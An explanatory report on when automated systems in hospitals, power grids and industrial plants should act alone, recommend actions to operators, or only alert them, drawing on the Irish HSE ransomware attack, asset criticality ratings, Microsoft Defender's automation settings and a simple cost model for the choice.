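# Human oversight of automated responses in critical infrastructure: which actions an AI system takes alone and which it suggests to operators

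## What automated responses are and the three ways of handling them

An automated response is an action that a computer system selects after it detects a fault or an attack, such as disconnecting a device from a network or resetting a controller. Hospitals, industrial plants, power grids and water systems have used simple versions for decades, and they increasingly use AI to detect problems and select responses. Whoever installs such a system must decide whether it carries out the action itself, proposes the action to an operator and waits for an answer, or only reports what it has found. The operator is the person responsible for the affected system, such as a control-room worker, a security analyst or a clinician.

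Suppose nurses in an intensive-care unit use a workstation to read medication charts and laboratory results. At three in the morning, security software detects one program on it collecting passwords and another renaming files in bulk. Both are common signs of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment for the key.

Suppose the system disconnects the workstation from the network by itself. If the attack is real, the hospital has probably contained it and lost the use of only one computer. If the signs came from a technician's maintenance script, the nurses have needlessly lost access to their charts mid-shift, and a dose may be late while someone looks for the paper copy.

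If the system instead proposes the cut-off to the analyst on duty, the analyst can ring the ward and find out about the maintenance script. But a real attacker keeps working while the proposal waits, and an analyst who approves a wrong proposal does the ward the same harm as the software acting alone. If the system only sends an alert, a false alarm doesn't disrupt the ward, but stopping a real attack depends on somebody reading the alert and knowing what to do next.

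In mid-March 2021, an employee of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, opened a malicious Excel file attached to an email. On 31 March, according to The Irish Times, antivirus software on that workstation detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use. The software did not block them because it was running in monitor mode, according to the law firm BLG (2022). By 6 May nobody had identified an incident, and on 14 May the ransomware ran. The technology news site The Stack reported that the attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's IT and that 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. Full recovery took four months, according to HHS, the US health department. The timeline comes from PwC's *Independent Post Incident Review* (2021), which the HSE commissioned.

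Setting the antivirus software to block might have helped in the spring of 2021, but blocking two tools on one machine might also have sent the attackers looking for another way in. We can't know what would have happened. Alerts did work elsewhere in the same attack, where BLG describes how one independent hospital and the Department of Health acted on theirs and stopped the ransomware, partly by forcing password resets.

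Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026) warn in *Self-Healing by design*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO on cyber defence for ships and aircraft, that overreaction and inaction can both harm operations. In one of their examples, a crew may want to keep an important radar running even though an attacker has probably compromised it. Staff in an intensive-care unit could reasonably want the same for their workstation during an emergency.

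### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure is the assets and systems a society needs for its vital functions, including health, safety, security and economic well-being. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes this definition from the European Union, whose 2022 directive on critical entities covers 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

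Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. When office IT fails, people lose data or access to it, but an OT failure can make a tank overflow or a turbine break apart. OT equipment is often old, and it may have to react within strict time limits that an AI system cannot always meet.

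Both of those difficulties appear in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote as one of nine agencies from seven countries. The agencies distinguish safety from security. A safe system does not injure people or damage property, while security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. Automated responses are hard to get right partly because safety and security can conflict. Security may require switching off a controller that an intruder has reached, when safety requires the controller to keep running.

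The intensive-care workstation is IT, an ordinary computer on a hospital network. The building management system that runs the hospital's ventilation is OT. A ventilator or an infusion pump also controls a physical process, as OT does, but hospitals usually class it as a medical device. The connection between IT and these other systems matters more than the boundary, because an action on the IT side can affect a patient.

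Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe where equipment sits in an industrial site. The model is a hierarchy that runs from the machinery up to the business offices. CISA and its co-authors list established and potential AI uses at each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models and to identify significant deviations |
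| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate one process or production line | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and screens through which staff watch one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators that they may need to correct it |
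| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that manage production across a site, and databases of past process readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Improving workflows; analysing OT and IT data together to detect threats and choose protective measures |

This table includes all three ways of handling a response. At level 1 a model may balance a load on its own, at level 2 it may send an alert, and at level 3 it may make recommendations. The agencies give these as examples and do not derive a rule from them, but the order makes engineering sense because a local controller often has to act before an operator could approve the action. Predictive machine-learning models are typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typical of levels 4 and 5,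 where they may work on data exported from the plant.

An action's consequences also depend on the level. Isolating an office computer at level 4 inconveniences its user, but isolating an operator's screen at level 2 can leave the controllers beneath it running a process that nobody can see.

### Security responses and control responses

A security response is an action taken to counter an intrusion. Bernardez Molina, Gómez Mármol and Nespoli (2023), in *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems*, describe the usual sequence. After an attacker infects a device, an intrusion detection system detects the malware and sends an alarm to an intrusion response system, which identifies the type of threat, then selects and applies a countermeasure. A separate intrusion prevention system monitors network traffic throughout to block attacks before they do damage. AI can help at each stage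 by recognising unusual patterns in large volumes of data or by comparing the current threat with past ones.

Typical security actions are isolating a machine and blocking malicious traffic. The Irish case also includes forced password resets. Finner and colleagues work with a more drastic action, which stops a piece of software and restarts it from a clean copy to remove malware that exists only in its memory. This causes little disruption for a web server if identical copies can take over its work, but requires much more care for a navigation display that must retain information about where the ship is going.

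A control response is a reaction to a physical or clinical disturbance. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when the current runs too high. A water plant shuts a dosing valve when a chlorine reading leaves its permitted range, and an insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor suspends delivery when the patient's blood sugar drops too low. Sharma and Pursiainen give the clearest case for leaving people out of the decision, which is when a human is physically too slow, as in balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds or stopping an electrical failure from cascading.

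Control responses have the longer history. Many use fixed logic that engineers can inspect line by line, with no machine learning. Automated security responses are less mature. Bernardez Molina and colleagues selected 22 leading publications from 2018 to 2023 and found that research had concentrated on detecting attacks, while responding to them still relied heavily on people. Three years later, Finner and colleagues still found few working implementations, and several of the commercial ones protected network communication but not OT or applications.

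The bigger difference is that an intruder, unlike a rising current, tries hard to pass as a member of staff. An intruder who learns that a hospital disconnects any workstation showing certain signs could also fake those signs and cause the hospital to shut down its own wards. Good performance against ordinary faults is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave under attack.

In practice the two families overlap. A pump may behave strangely because a bearing is worn or because someone is tampering with its controller, and the two may look the same for the first few seconds. Finner and colleagues want systems to correct abnormal behaviour quickly, whether or not anyone has classified it as malicious. This saves time, but it may erase evidence that investigators need, or fix a symptom while an intruder stays in the system.

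### Automatic, recommendation and alert-only mode

In *automatic mode*, the system acts without waiting for human approval. It may tell people about the action, and they may be able to reverse it.

In *recommendation mode*, the system proposes a specific action and waits for an operator to approve or reject it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes such a workflow for network security, in which the software prepares the background to the incident and recommends an action, and an administrator decides. The decision is recorded separately from the outcome because a firewall error can prevent an approved action from taking effect. If a hospital records only "not isolated", its staff cannot tell later whether the analyst refused or the command failed.

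In *alert-only mode* the system tells a person what it has detected and takes no action. Finner and colleagues describe a low level of autonomy at which the system mainly keeps logs and does not contact the user or the security specialist. An organisation that mistakes these logs for alerts has a serious gap in its defences.

Each action has its own mode, and one system can use all three. Whether a system is autonomous therefore depends on the action. At the medium level that Finner and colleagues describe, the system may make limited configuration changes alone but must get approval for several other actions. Security software on a hospital's intensive-care network might delete a known malicious file automatically, propose isolating the workstation, and only raise an alert about the server that manages the infusion pumps.

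Much of the literature describes the same choices by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of detection, decision and action. Sharma and Pursiainen separate four arrangements:

- With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot proceed without approval. This is recommendation mode.
- With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can interrupt it or take control. This is automatic mode with someone watching.
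- With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts within preset safety limits and nobody routinely intervenes. This is automatic mode too.
- With a human *in command*, people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds within which the AI operates.

They rightly treat the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop as the crucial one. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop must intervene to stop it. If the analyst is away from the desk, the intensive-care workstation stays connected under the first arrangement and goes offline under the second. Being in command differs from the other three because people exercise it before an incident begins, and it can be combined with any mode. These terms don't naturally cover alert-only mode, because the human does all the deciding and acting.

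Waiting for a person takes time, though how much is poorly documented. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets out a five-level scale for IT operations. It gives illustrative repair times of roughly 10 to 30 minutes when the software suggests actions and a human decides, and 1 to 5 minutes when the software acts alone within predefined, reversible limits. Nobody measured these times, so they show at most what designers expect to gain. A 20-minute wait may hardly matter for a slow leak, but it could decide the outcome if ransomware is already spreading.

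Organisations also move between modes over time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) traces network operations from engineers typing commands by hand to scripts and fixed rules, then to AI that recommends actions, and finally to AI agents that diagnose a failure, repair it and check the result. It proposes extending the agents' authority in steps. Finner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with low autonomy and raising it as the system gets better at tracking its own state and the organisation's priorities. A description of how a site divides decisions between software and operators can go out of date within months.

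### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were working out these arrangements long before modern AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Murky water and a delayed signal kept an operator at the surface from steering every movement well, and fully autonomous robots did not exist, so the practical option was to have a computer handle short stretches of work under a person's supervision. Their report contains a scale of ten levels that researchers still cite, given here in the form that later writers usually reproduce.

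| Level | What the computer does | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts | Alert-only, or no system at all |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Between alert-only and recommendation |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Between alert-only and recommendation |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Recommendation |
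| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Automatic |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Automatic |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Automatic |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Automatic |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Automatic |

Level 6 is awkward to classify because it looks like a request for approval, and vendors could easily sell it as one. Finner and colleagues propose something very similar for OpPic, their demonstration program for steering a vehicle. Before the software restarts its main display component, the user sees a countdown with buttons to execute the restart now or postpone it. A user watching the screen can control the restart, but if the user is looking elsewhere, the countdown runs out and the restart goes ahead. This report therefore counts level 6 as automatic mode, because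 the action happens if nobody responds. From level 7 upward the computer acts in every case, and the levels differ mostly in how much people learn about it afterwards.

At the other end of the table, the HSE's antivirus software is at level 1, the same as having no software at all, even though it recognised two attack tools weeks before the disaster. The scale mostly ranks who chooses and who acts, so detecting a threat doesn't raise a system's level.

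Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On the intensive-care workstation, the software gathers and analyses the same data in all three modes. In alert-only mode it stops there. In recommendation mode it also selects an action, and carries it out once the analyst agrees. In automatic mode it completes all four stages without waiting for the analyst.

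So a system can be highly automated in its analysis but take no action on its own, as with the HSE's antivirus software. The reverse is just as common. An old-fashioned protective relay does almost no analysis beyond comparing one current with one threshold, yet it decides and acts without an operator. Better AI analysis therefore doesn't by itself justify automatic action. A hospital can buy a much better detector and still leave every decision to its staff. A power company can let a crude device trip a line because the consequences of that action are well understood.

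Automation changes the human's job even when a human still takes the action. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that it changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, including workload, situational awareness and loss of skill, and only then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. An analyst who once read raw network records and now reads a ranked list of threats still makes every decision, but relies on the software's selection and ranking to do so, and may never look at a machine that the software left off the list.

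## How assets and actions are rated for criticality

Before an organisation can choose a mode for an action, it has to know how much harm the action could do. It records this in criticality ratings, which are labels or scores for how much harm follows if an asset stops working, or if a person or program wrongly acts on it. To produce a rating, staff list their assets, trace what depends on each, and score the harm if it stops. They also need to score each action the software could take on the asset, a step that is easy to leave out.

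### Listing assets and tracing what depends on them

CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with eight other agencies, describes how to build an OT inventory. Staff inspect the site, survey the network, and record details of each asset. The agencies give high priority to 14 of these details, including the asset's role, location and criticality. They give only medium priority to its owner, its backup schedule and the clean software image it started from. This ranking suits a search for vulnerable equipment, but the medium-priority details matter more for automated responses, because an analyst needs to know whom to call and whether anyone can restore the machine.

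The agencies also exclude risks to human life, health and property from the guide's scope, so a plant that follows it still needs its safety engineers to work out what happens physically when a controller stops.

In *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners warn that building the asset list by active scanning, which sends queries to every device, can freeze or crash old equipment. Passive monitoring is safer because it only listens to traffic, but it can miss a device that rarely communicates. The NCSC therefore recommends combining several sources, including design documents, configuration files and what staff remember.

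The NCSC wants a record of what each asset depends on and what depends on it. In a hospital, for example, nurses on every ward need the domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network, to open a medication chart. This dependency is easy to miss until someone traces the connections, because the domain controller looks like any other server and is located away from patients.

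Network records show only part of this. They won't show that the night staff print their paper backup charts from one workstation, so somebody has to ask the staff.

### Scoring the harm if an asset stops

The NCSC divides criticality into business, safety and security. Business criticality depends on whether a failure would stop the process or reduce its output, safety criticality on whether it would hurt people or damage equipment, and security criticality on whether it would expose the rest of the system to unacceptable risk. Staff also record how exposed the asset is to attackers and which functions the organisation loses if the asset is unavailable.

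The assets that matter most to operations are not always the easiest to attack. In the NCSC's example, a firewall at the edge of the network matters less to daily operations than a safety controller, but attackers can reach it more easily. The firewall may also have a backup. Cutting off one of the two then causes little disruption, provided the other is working at that moment. Software that relies on a two-year-old entry marking the firewall as "redundant" could switch off the last one working.

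Electricity companies in North America use fixed thresholds instead of judgement. *CIP-002-8*, a standard that the board of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) adopted in December 2024, sorts the computer systems behind the bulk power grid into high, medium and low impact. High impact includes the systems in control centres that balance at least 3,000 megawatts of generation. Medium impact includes systems shared between generating units at one plant, if they could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes. These thresholds make ratings comparable between companies and make it hard to argue for a lower rating. But they are based on harm to the grid as a whole, so equipment that is vital to one hospital can still be rated low impact.

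The Federal Register (2013) also uses the 15-minute test in its definition of a grid cyber asset. An asset qualifies if its being unavailable, degraded or misused would harm the grid within 15 minutes. For automated responses, a high rating is a reason to cut off an intruder quickly if the danger is misuse, but a reason to hesitate if the danger is unavailability, because isolating a controller makes it unavailable. Many important assets are dangerous in both ways, so the software cannot use a "critical" label alone to decide whether to isolate them.

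### Scoring the action by reach, duration and reversibility

Actions should be scored separately from assets, because two actions on the same asset can have very different effects. For example, blocking a hospital domain controller's connection to one unknown foreign address leaves every login working, while isolating the server prevents staff from logging in.

*Reach* is how many people and processes lose something. Microsoft Defender, a security product, can act automatically against attacks in progress, and Microsoft describes two ways this feature, called automatic attack disruption, can respond to a stolen account. "Contain user" blocks the account's activity on devices that Defender protects but leaves the account enabled. "Disable user" suspends the account in the organisation's directory, and also in Microsoft's cloud directory if the two are linked. Both stop the thief, but the second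 can also lock the real owner out of email and everything else that uses the account.

*Duration* is how long the loss lasts, and it is best compared with how long the process can manage without the asset. Billing staff can manage without a computer until morning, but nurses in intensive care may need theirs within minutes. Defender's automatic device isolation has a time limit, which helps only if it is shorter than the time the nurses can manage without the computer.

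*Reversibility* is how completely people can restore the earlier situation. The rating should cover both the effort of undoing the command and the harm that remains afterwards. Microsoft points out that security teams can undo all the automatic actions taken by its attack disruption feature, but undoing an action restores the setting without reversing its consequences. For example, an analyst can reconnect a workstation in seconds, but a patient may already have missed a dose while it was disconnected.

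A useful way to rate an automated action is to assume that the detection that triggered it is wrong. *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) calls an automated action "low-regret" if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the intelligence behind it is correct. Frick's team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked with indicators of compromise, which are clues such as the address of a server that criminals use. Their software checked whether anyone in the organisation had ever connected to the address. If nobody had, blocking it was very unlikely to hurt anyone, so the software blocked it without asking. In pilot work, up to 99% of valid incoming indicators passed this test.

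The figure is so high because nobody was using the addresses it covers. It can't be applied to isolating workstations, which people do use. It does show that an organisation can automate a very large number of small decisions its analysts would otherwise make, without first being certain about each threat.

The next table applies the method to an invented hospital, using illustrative scores. Each cell gives the harm if the detection is false. The table assumes that infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, keep running on their last settings when they lose the network. A real hospital would have to check that its pumps do this.

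| Asset and harm if it stops | Block one outside connection | Isolate the device or network | Disable an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing computer: low | Low: one website stops loading | Low: invoices wait until morning | Medium: the clerk also loses email and every other system |
| Ward workstation: high | Low: charts still open | Medium if another workstation is nearby, high if not | High if the whole ward shares one login |
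| Domain controller: very high | Low: logins continue | Very high: staff across the hospital cannot log in | Medium: one administrator loses access and a colleague takes over |
| Infusion-pump network: very high | Medium: the manufacturer may lose remote support | High: pumps run on, but nurses lose central monitoring | High: the pump server's own account stops, so new settings reach no pump |

The hospital needs to rate both its assets and the actions it can take on them. The domain controller is one of its most critical assets, but one of the actions against it, a block, is nearly harmless, and a hospital that rated only assets would wake an analyst to approve it. The billing computer is the least critical asset, but disabling its user's account does more harm than isolating the machine. Rating only actions would treat isolating the billing computer and isolating the pumps as the same decision.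 A gating rule can weigh the asset and action ratings against the strength of the evidence.

### Microsoft Defender's automation levels and exclusions

In Defender, administrators sort devices into groups and give each group an automation level. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels.

| Level | What Defender does |
|---|---|
| Full | Contains devices automatically when it detects a threat |
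| Semi, core folders | Investigates and repairs automatically, but needs approval to change core system folders |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Repairs temporary and download folders automatically, and needs approval for everything else |
| Semi, all folders | Investigates automatically, and needs approval for every repair |
| No automated response | Neither investigates nor responds automatically |

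According to Microsoft's current configuration guide, Defender can start automatic attack disruption without manual approval even at the semi level, where an administrator has chosen to require approval for all folders. The names of the automation levels could lead administrators to expect otherwise. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* explains that the levels govern the repairs that follow an automated investigation. Attack disruption is a separate feature that acts on whole devices and accounts.

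A hospital could put its intensive-care workstations on the semi level as a precaution and still have one automatically contained without human approval. To keep a group of devices out of automatic containment, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which also switches off automated investigation. Microsoft advises using that setting for only a limited number of devices. Administrators exclude user accounts and network addresses in separate lists, so nurses may still be locked out if the hospital protects a workstation but forgets their shared login.

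Microsoft argues for leaving automation on partly because its detectors are accurate. It reports keeping its confidence level for containment actions at 99% or higher, measured as the detectors' precision. Up to about one containment in a hundred could still be a mistake. A mistake on a billing computer lowers precision as much as one on a computer in intensive care, so criticality ratings are needed to distinguish them.

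Microsoft has started to build action ratings into Defender for the most critical servers. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) describes a narrower form of containment for domain controllers and for the servers that assign and look up network addresses. Defender identifies the server's role and blocks only the functions that the attacker is using, so the server can keep doing its main job. Full automatic isolation, which Microsoft added in 2026, works only on workstations.

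Defender also uses criticality when it weighs evidence. Critical servers have less routine activity than office computers, so a faint sign of trouble on a critical server is more likely to be real. DorFenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, reports that this approach stopped attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents that triggered it, and that in another 40% Defender acted on weak signals it would previously have missed. These are the vendor's own figures, and the source does not give the number of incidents or mistaken disruptions.

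This reverses the usual rule that more critical assets call for more caution. Acting on weaker evidence is defensible when the action is narrow, because a mistake does little harm, but it would be reckless when the action is full isolation.

### AISA, a design that asks an expert about critical assets

*Autonomous AI-based Cybersecurity Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (Paulraj, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2025) proposes AISA, a system that uses asset ratings to decide when to ask a person. In the paper's power grid example, a controller that manages several substations begins sending unusual outbound traffic.

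AISA's scanner finds a known flaw in the controller's firmware, its built-in software. AISA immediately adds a firewall rule that cuts the controller off from internet-facing connections. It then calculates an impact score from the flaw's severity, the controller's criticality and exposure, any known attacks that exploit the flaw, and the systems that depend on the controller. The score is 0.97, which puts the controller at the top of the repair queue. AISA proposes a full repair, which involves isolating the controller, upgrading its firmware and restarting it. Because the controller is business-critical, an expert checks that the new firmware is compatible and that the repair won't interrupt the power supply. AISA carries out the repair only after the expert approves it.

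It makes sense to change the firewall immediately and wait on the firmware, because a firewall rule is easy to remove, while a failed upgrade could leave the controller useless. But AISA changes the firewall because it rates the *threat* as high-risk, and it analyses the controller's dependencies only afterwards. If another substation received data over one of the blocked connections, it would lose that data before an expert had seen anything.

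A more serious gap in the paper's algorithm is that AISA checks whether the application is critical, and asks for approval, only when the AI has written a new script. If AISA finds an existing repair script, it runs it without these steps. A script that restarts a controller could therefore run unapproved because somebody had used it before, even though the worked example sends this kind of repair to an expert. A script that was safe in the past may not be safe while the backup controller is out for maintenance.

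Paulraj and colleagues project large benefits, including a fall in average downtime from 21 days to half a day, but they assume, among other things, that automation cuts recovery time by 60%. A grid operator can't tell from these figures whether the approval step would catch a bad repair.

### Ratings that change with the plant or the patient

The harm from a wrong action on an asset can change while the asset's inventory entry stays the same. An infusion pump in a storeroom can lose its network connection without anyone noticing, but an hour later the same pump may be giving a patient the drug that keeps their blood pressure up.

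Industrial plants have similar changes of state. Kelsey Collington and colleagues, writing for BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, point out that a nuclear power station raises different considerations when it is generating electricity and when it is shut down for an outage. Engineers install upgrades during planned outages, so they are more likely to introduce a security problem then. During normal generation, detection software has a steadier baseline of ordinary behaviour and should produce fewer false alarms.

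During an outage, the software may be wrong more often, but many of its mistakes will matter less because the turbine is already stopped. Nuclear fuel still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down, though, so the station shouldn't lower the rating of its cooling systems along with the rest. Collington and colleagues recommend breaking systems down as far as is practical and judging each task separately, which would give the turbine and the cooling systems their own ratings.

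Official ratings change slowly. Under NERC's standard, companies review their ratings at least once every 15 months and rate a power plant by its highest capability over the previous 12 months, so a plant that shut down yesterday keeps its rating. This is reasonable for deciding how well to protect the plant's computers year-round, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to isolate one of them at a given moment.

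A hospital or plant could keep a stable rating for each asset and use live information to adjust the scores of particular actions. For example, the server that manages a hospital's infusion pumps may already record which ones are running. If that information stops arriving, it is safest to assume that every pump is attached to a patient. An intruder could also alter the information so that a busy pump appears idle. To guard against this, the hospital could let the software make a rating stricter on its own, but require a second source or a person to relax it.

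Current products do not always let an organisation temporarily change its limits on response actions. In 2026 Microsoft released a preview feature that lets an organisation choose which remote response actions it permits on each high-value machine. The organisation makes this choice when it installs Defender on the machine and can't change it after deployment. This stops an intruder with an administrator's stolen password from loosening the limits, but it also stops a hospital from adjusting them for a maintenance weekend.

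### How ratings go wrong

The most basic failure is an inventory that is missing or out of date. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance on how OT can build a ‘definitive record’* (2025) cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which only 42% of 620 IT and security practitioners said their organisation had an asset inventory programme. The survey wasn't limited to OT, and having a programme doesn't guarantee an accurate list. NERC's standard doesn't require companies to list their low-impact systems individually, so a company can comply fully and still have no entries for those systems that a gating rule could look up.

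Asset inventories go out of date fastest when staff are busiest. If an engineer replaces a failed controller at night and doesn't record it, security software may later treat the replacement as an unknown device. Defender can automatically block the network addresses of unidentified devices that it links to an attack. Unrated equipment may therefore be easier to cut off than rated equipment. CISA and its co-authors want staff to update the inventory whenever they add or remove a device, including during emergencies.

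Even when the list is complete, an action can have unexpected effects because of hidden dependencies. For example, some organisations run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable an account that attack disruption has just disabled, letting the attacker back in. New connections can also create dependencies. The NCSC advises organisations to ask, before adding a connection, whether it will make the system reliant on outside services and so harder to isolate during an incident.

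Ratings also tend to creep upwards. Few department heads want to declare their own equipment unimportant, and anyone who rates an asset too low may get the blame after an accident. NERC also penalises companies for putting systems in too low a category, but its table of violations has no penalty for putting them in too high a category. Grid companies have a reason to resist higher ratings, because these bring more security requirements. A hospital department that calls everything critical may face no consequences itself, while the analysts receive a request for approval for every action the software proposes.

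A lack of information also keeps organisations from automating responses. *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2018) identifies this as the main obstacle for most organisations, which automate nothing because they don't believe they can reliably judge what a threat or a response would do to their systems. Scoring actions separately from assets eases the problem. A department can insist that its server is vital and still agree that the software may block an address nobody has ever used.

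The last failure comes from trying to protect critical assets by exempting them from automated responses. Attackers want those assets most. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware in more than 35% of cases. A hospital that exempts its domain controller because isolating it would be disruptive may leave one of the attackers' main targets with the weakest defence.

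Vendors give conflicting advice about excluding critical devices from response actions. Microsoft discourages exclusions in Defender, but for its managed service, in which its own experts respond to attacks for customers, it tells customers to put high-value or sensitive devices on an exclusion list. The experts then only give guidance on those devices. Trend Micro, a rival security company, recommends excluding critical devices from certain response actions because those actions could obstruct key operations. Expel, which monitors security for other organisations, lets customers list machines that it should always or never contain. Once a customer has made a list, Expel asks them to decide what to do about any machine that isn't on it.

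Trend Micro's wording is the most useful because it excludes a device from certain actions rather than all of them. A hospital can forbid the software to isolate its domain controller but still let it block individual connections. If the hospital forbids every automatic action on that server, it needs someone on duty who can act within minutes. Otherwise its most important server will be no better protected than the HSE's infected workstation was.

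## The rule that chooses between acting, asking and alerting

A gating rule assigns each action the software proposes to automatic, recommendation or alert-only mode. Two of its criteria often conflict, since a severe threat is a reason to act at once and a critical asset is a reason to ask an operator first.

On many machines only one of these reasons applies. If ransomware appears on a billing computer, the hospital can isolate the machine immediately, because a mistake would only interrupt a clerk's work. If somebody mistypes a password five times on an intensive-care workstation, an analyst can investigate at the end of the shift. The hardest case is ransomware on the intensive-care workstation, where waiting and wrongly isolating the machine are both dangerous. A rule based only on the threat would isolate the machine, and one based only on the asset would wait for an analyst.

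### A rule based on risk levels

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (September 2026) describes one of the simplest gating rules, in a system designed for school and university networks.

| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| High | The software may contain the threat immediately, for instance with a temporary firewall block, if current policy and safety checks allow it |
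| Medium | The software proposes an action, and an administrator approves or rejects it |
| Low | The software puts the source on a watchlist, and repeated activity can lead to escalation |

Fixed rules set the risk level from features of the alert, such as the type of attack and how often it has occurred. A small language model then explains the alert and suggests what to investigate. It can't change the risk level, choose the response or control the firewall, so a wrong explanation may mislead an administrator but can't block anyone by itself.

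The design protects important machines with a whitelist of addresses that the software must not block. The software checks the list when an alert arrives and again just before acting, in case somebody has added an address in between. In a hospital, the software could automatically cut off an infected intensive-care workstation if it was missing from the whitelist, and would leave it connected if it was listed. Operators can't use the whitelist to mark a machine that the software should isolate only after somebody has rung the ward.

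The designers ran 96 functional and integration tests, and all gave the expected result. Thirty of them checked whether the rules assigned the right risk level and response, including for alerts at the boundaries between levels. The tests show that the software follows its rule, but they can't show whether the rule is a good one, because the designers simulated the alerts, ran everything on one computer and chose the thresholds in advance instead of deriving them from real traffic. No administrators tried the system in daily work, so nobody knows how often it would block a legitimate user or how long a proposal would wait for an answer.

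The designers also compared the software's performance with and without the language model. Using only fixed rules and stored guidance, the software met every automatic quality check in all 30 runs. With the model added, it did so in only 18, and a filter had to correct the model's output in every run. The model also added 38 seconds on average, and when eight medium-risk alerts arrived together, one waited almost two minutes to be processed. The model analyses high-risk alerts only after containment, so it doesn't delay containment, but administrators wait longer for proposals on medium-risk alerts. Whether that delay matters depends on how much harm an attacker can do in the meantime.

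### Weighing delay against a mistaken action

The following calculation is an illustration of how a gating rule could take delay into account. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the threat is real.
- *R* is the cost of acting, such as the lost use of a workstation.
- *c* is the harm a real attack does in each period of delay.
- *n* is the number of periods spent waiting for the operator.
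- *a* is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator approves.

If the software acts alone, it always incurs the cost R. If it asks first, a real attack does harm worth cn during the wait, and then the operator approves the action, which costs R as well. A false alarm costs R only if the operator wrongly approves the action. The expected costs are therefore:

Acting alone: R

Asking first: p(cn + R) + (1 − p)aR

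Acting alone is cheaper when the expected harm from delay, p × cn, is greater than the expected saving from the operator's rejections, (1 − p) × R(1 − a). Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > R(1 − a) / (R(1 − a) + cn)

Suppose an attack does 10 units of harm every thirty seconds and the operator takes five minutes to answer. The delay lasts ten periods, so cn is 100. If the operator never approves a wrong recommendation and the action does 3 units of harm, the threshold is about 0.03, and the software should act alone on any suspected attack that has more than a 3% chance of being real. If the action does 300 units of harm, the threshold rises to 0.75.

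| Cost of acting (R) | Threshold if the operator approves no wrong recommendations | If the operator approves half | If the operator approves nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The thresholds fall from left to right, so the case for automatic action is stronger when the operator is less careful. Waiting for the operator's approval helps only if it prevents mistakes. If the operator approves everything, asking only adds delay. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, suggests that *a* is rarely zero.

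However, a low threshold here means only that acting alone is better than asking, and both may be worse than alert-only mode. Suppose an operator who receives an alert without a recommendation needs fifteen minutes to work out what to do, but never acts on a false alarm. The expected cost is then p(300 + R). If R is 300 and the operator would approve half of all wrong recommendations, alert-only mode has the lowest expected cost when p is below about 0.43, recommendation mode when p is between 0.43 and 0.6, and automatic mode when p is higher. If the operator approved no wrong recommendations, alert-only mode would never have the lowest expected cost, since it would only be slower. And if nobody reads the alert, as happened at the HSE, the expected cost of alert-only mode is much higher than this formula gives.

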